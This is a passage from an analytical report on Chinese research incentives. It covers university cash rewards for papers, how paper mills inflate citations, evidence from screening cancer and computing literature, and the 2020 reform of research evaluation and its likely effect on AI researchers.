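Another check is whether American researchers use Chinese AI models in their own work. Using a model means relying on its results, which is a bigger commitment than citing a paper, but price, licensing and ease of access also affect the choice. The models' performance is less closely tied to the quality of published papers, because it depends on computing power, data and engineering. CSET also cautions that papers give an incomplete picture of fields in which companies do much of the work and publish less of it.

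## Publication rewards, paper mills and the 2020 evaluation reform

One possible cause of China's home bias is how its universities rewarded publication. For about three decades they paid researchers cash for papers in journals covered by Web of Science and counted the same papers toward promotions and degrees.

### What universities paid for a paper

The physics department at Nanjing University began paying for published papers around 1990, at $25 each. Nanjing led Chinese universities in Web of Science papers for seven years running in the 1990s, and other universities copied its scheme. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 reward policies that 100 universities issued between 1999 and 2016. Payments ranged from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper, and most policies limited payment to the first author.

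| Average payment for one paper in | 2008 | 2016 | Elite universities, 2016 | Ordinary universities, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI*, a minor library science journal | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

A newly hired professor earned about $3,100 a year in basic salary, so the reward for one *PLOS One* paper at an ordinary university was more than half a year's pay. The comparison is rough, because the salary figure comes from a 2012 book and is adjusted for China's lower prices, while the reward figures are not.

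One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers on crystal structures in a single journal and collected more than half of the reward money the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Earning this much did not require fraud, but the rewards made quick, repetitive work far more profitable than a long project.

Only 15 of the 168 policies paid for citations directly, and elite universities issued nearly all of those. Most policies based the payment on the journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers) or on a ranking derived from it. Cash therefore gave researchers a strong reason to publish in well-cited journals but seldom a reason to seek citations to their own work, which came instead from promotion and funding. In their 2020 reform document, the education and science ministries say that citation counts and highly cited papers had become core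 indicators for professional titles, performance reviews, funding and university rankings.

Quan and colleagues did not test whether larger rewards produced more papers. Their sample was not random, and its ordinary universities were larger and more productive than most. The elite universities had already begun to change their rewards. Zhejiang University paid $600 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2010 and nothing in 2015. In *Cited papers outdated way to evaluate researchers*, Yuan (2020), of the University of Science and Technology of China, writes that the top universities lost interest long ago in counting papers in Science Citation Index (SCI) journals. Yuan adds that "SCI worship" survived mostly elsewhere. If so, the pressure to publish filler was strongest at universities that presumably contribute little to the leading AI conferences.

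### How a paper mill produces citations

Researchers who can't write as many papers as they need can buy them from paper mills. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) describe how mills write manuscripts from templates, changing the gene or the disease and inventing or reusing the data. The mills sell authorship places, often to people who have never worked together, and may send a manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts it. Some also bribe editors or rig the peer review. Richardson and colleagues (2025) found signs of brokers working with networks of editors and authors to get such papers past normal review.

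A mill can also fill its papers' reference lists as it likes. Suppose it publishes 1,000 papers a year, and each cites five papers it sold the year before. Each earlier paper then gains five citations on average. That is enough to pass the OECD's "high-impact" threshold of about one citation a year, but far too few for Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most-cited AI papers.

If a paper mill's customers all work in China, the citations they buy are domestic and show up as home bias. If the mill sells to customers in several countries, many of the citations will look like foreign interest in Chinese research, so discounting domestic citations would still leave some of the purchased ones in place.

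### The evidence from cancer research

The most direct evidence that mills inflate citation counts concerns cancer research, not AI. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues screened 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact molecular oncology journals. According to *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, their software flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3 percent, as resembling known paper-mill products. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest and tended to cite one another. Barnett attributes this to customers buying citations as part of the deal.

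Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) puts the citation advantage of flagged papers at 50 to 100 percent within one to three years of publication. At that rate, the flagged eighth of the papers would receive 17 to 22 percent of the citations. Barnett and colleagues estimate that paper-mill articles raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10 to 21 percent, depending on the year.

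Adam Day, founder of the research data company Clear Skies, objects that earlier work found the software had mistaken genuine papers for fakes. Barnett replies that some of the 4,085 papers may well be genuine, but that the sample is too large for this to change the overall pattern.

That reply is only partly convincing, since a large sample reduces random error but not consistent bias. If the software tends to flag genuine papers on fashionable subjects, those papers would attract citations quickly anyway. A better defence is that the flagged papers had fewer readers and fewer online visits than the others, whereas genuine papers on fashionable subjects should have had more.

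False positives matter more when the software is used to compare countries. Scancar, Barnett and colleagues trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. Only 101 of the presumably genuine papers came from mainland China, and all of those had appeared in four elite journals. The training set therefore had almost no ordinary, honest Chinese papers. The software's 91 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how well it classifies such papers, because the test papers had the same gap.

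When Scancar and colleagues ran the screen on 2.6 million cancer papers, it flagged 36 percent of those from China. Their totals imply a rate of about 4 percent for the rest of the world. They call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". Some of the ninefold gap could come from the training data, but the screen would have to be very poor to produce all of it.

Retractions are a less speculative measure, but a much less complete one. Times Higher Education's *China ‘spends $7 million’ on research for retracted papers* (2026) reports that authors at Chinese institutions account for the largest share of the world's retractions, and that China's retraction rate is above the global average. The share alone would be unremarkable, given how much China publishes. China Daily's *China now a key contributor to global scientific knowledge* (2026) puts China's share of the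 world's basic research papers at 32.6 percent in 2024, so even an average retraction rate would give it about a third of the total.

The retraction rate also depends on how hard journals and universities look for problems. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers over twenty years. The database they used, kept by the watchdog Retraction Watch, held about 64,000 retractions for all causes in June 2025. Most suspect papers therefore remain in the literature, and their references still count toward other papers' citation totals.

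### Paper mills in computing

Computing has had scandals too. After buying Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years. The retractions included papers in *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience*, which published a lot of applied machine learning.

Conference proceedings have the problem too. *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026), a post on the research-integrity blog For Better Science, quotes a study that identified 1,720 problematic papers in 286 lower-prestige conference proceedings from IEEE, a large engineering publisher. These papers made up 23.5 percent of the worst-affected conference. The study found citation manipulation among them, along with a suspicious number of papers with exactly six authors. An advertisement in *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of 18,710 paper-mill advertisements, may explain the six-author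 pattern, since it offers author places on IEEE papers with six authors per title and acceptance within 45 to 60 days.

Neither source points mainly to China. The 1,720 papers had authors from 55 countries. *BuyTheBy* lists prices in dollars, euros and the currencies of India, Ukraine, Uzbekistan and Russia, but not in yuan. Chinese customers may use other sellers. Still, this evidence doesn't support applying the Chinese rate from cancer research to computing.

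*Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) describes a manual check of papers from a human-robot interaction conference between 2010 and 2024, which found eight pairs of nearly identical papers, all from Chinese institutions. The researchers suspect paper mills and reported the papers to the publisher, although authors recycling their own work can also produce duplicates. Sixteen papers in fifteen years is a small number, but they show that a specialist conference can miss fairly obvious duplication.

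None of this evidence concerns NeurIPS, ICML or the other leading machine learning conferences. Prestige doesn't guarantee that a venue is free of paper-mill work, since in cancer research the software flagged papers in 19 of the 20 high-impact journals. But a fake AI method would have some trouble becoming famous, because other researchers often run a popular method's code and would notice that it didn't work. Paper mills are therefore most likely to inflate China's total citations and its count of "high-impact" papers under the loosest definitions. It should be harder for them to get papers into the top 1 percent, and harder still to get them into the top 100.

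### What the ministries changed in 2020

The Chinese government issued two documents in February 2020 to curb the reward system. On 17 February, the science ministry issued measures, *关于破除科技评价中“唯论文”不良导向的若干措施（试行）* (科技部, 2020), that cover national research programmes, central research institutes, national prizes and talent schemes. On 18 February, it and the education ministry issued opinions, *关于规范高等学校 SCI 论文相关指标使用 树立正确评价导向的若干意见* (教育部、科技部, 2020), that cover universities.

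For basic research, the science ministry told evaluators to judge a few "representative works" on their content. The usual limit is five papers for a project, a prize or an individual researcher, ten for a team and 40 for an institute. At least a third of the papers should in principle come from Chinese journals. For applied projects, evaluators must not use papers as a criterion, and applicants must not be asked for them on application forms.

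The same measures bar research institutions and universities from tying bonuses to the number of papers or to impact factors. National programme money may not be used to reward publication. It can still be used to pay journal fees, but only for representative works and other high-quality papers, and a fee above 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) needs approval from the institution's academic committee.

The joint opinions tell universities to abolish rewards based directly on SCI metrics, and to stop using those metrics as a precondition for hiring or a direct basis for promotion. They use softer language for other practices, calling it "not appropriate" to set departments quotas of SCI papers or to require such papers for a degree. Universities in the national elite programme had to review their rules and report back by 31 July 2020. Other universities were to follow the document according to their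 own circumstances, although Quan and colleagues had found that ordinary universities paid the most per paper.

Both documents are part of a wider campaign called "breaking the five onlys". In research policy, the five are papers, talent titles, professional posts, degrees and awards, any of which an evaluator might use as the only test of a researcher. An earlier version left out talent titles. The joint opinions open with a different five: exam scores, admission rates, diplomas, papers and talent titles. The education ministry explains in *破除高等学校论文“SCI 至上” 树立正确评价导向* (教育部, 2020) that this list comes from a speech by Xi Jinping about education as a whole. Every version includes papers, and the 2020 documents deal almost entirely with them.

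### What happened afterwards

The new rules spread quickly, at least as written policy. Fujian province's science department (福建省科学技术厅, 2020) issued its own version in April, and Northwestern Polytechnical University (西北工业大学, 2020) adopted new evaluation rules in July. Li (2020), in *The End of Publish or Perish?*, reports that applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation of China could now list only five papers, without citation scores. In a July notice on research integrity, the science ministry and the foundation repeated the ban on tying bonuses to paper counts (科技部、自然科学基金委, 2020).

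Chen and Zhang (陈 and 张, 2020), in *科技评价走出“破”与“立”困局的思考与建议*, argue that abolishing the old criteria is easy compared with establishing new ones. Li reports that some scientists doubted peer review, which is subjective and can favour the well connected. Others worried that a Chinese list of journals would replace the SCI. The ministries never banned metrics outright, and their joint opinions encourage combining qualitative and quantitative assessment (British Council, *China to reduce use of SCI index for assessment of academic papers*, 2020).

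Later evidence suggests that the old habits have partly survived. In September 2026 China published an official list of the world's leading science and technology journals, according to CGTN's *China releases list of world's leading sci-tech journals* (2026). Universities could easily use such a list to judge their staff, though they don't have to. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, still blames China's paper mills on careers that depend on publications and citations, in Sami's *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* (2026). Li had expected Chinese researchers to send far fewer papers to SCI journals, but China's 32.6 percent share of basic research papers in 2024 does not suggest a general retreat from publishing. That share can't show whether the weakest papers became rarer.

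The government has also turned to punishment. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in October that China was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct. A serious crackdown should produce more retractions at first, so a rise over the next few years could mean enforcement is working.

### Whether the reform raises domestic citation

The preference for Chinese journals could raise the share of citations that come from within China, which critics already complain about. Researchers abroad are less likely to read these journals, especially those in Chinese. But Li notes that more than 60 percent of the 285 journals the government favours publish in English. Web of Science covers few Chinese-language journals, so it may not record citations between them. OpenAlex is more likely to include these citations.

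The effect is probably modest. A researcher listing five papers needs two from Chinese journals and can publish everything else anywhere. Suppose all Chinese researchers still moved a third of their papers to domestic journals, and the share of those papers' citations that came from within China rose from 60 to 80 percent. If the moved papers drew as many citations as before, the domestic share of citations to all Chinese papers would rise by less than 7 points.

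The domestic share among highly cited papers rose by 5 points between the two Japanese surveys. But it had been rising since long before the reform, and China's output was also growing, so the surveys can't isolate the rule's effect.

### Whether the reform reaches AI researchers

The joint opinions target SCI metrics, which describe journals, but many Chinese computer scientists are evaluated using a list from the China Computer Federation, a professional society that sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. A department that counts class A conference papers can keep doing so without using an SCI metric. The science ministry's measures encourage this to some extent, because they count papers presented at top conferences as high-quality work and let each institution's academic committee choose the conferences.

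The measures' ban on bonuses for paper counts does apply to conference papers. An AI researcher applying for a basic research grant with five NeurIPS papers would fall short of the one-third rule, which mentions only journals. Much AI work could count as applied research, and application forms for applied projects shouldn't include questions about papers.

About half of the AI papers in Stanford HAI's count appeared in journals, where SCI rewards had their full effect. These papers contribute heavily to the broad citation totals in which China leads. Conference lists, by contrast, give a class A paper the same credit whether or not anyone cites it, so researchers judged by them have good reason to submit many papers to NeurIPS but less reason to buy citations.
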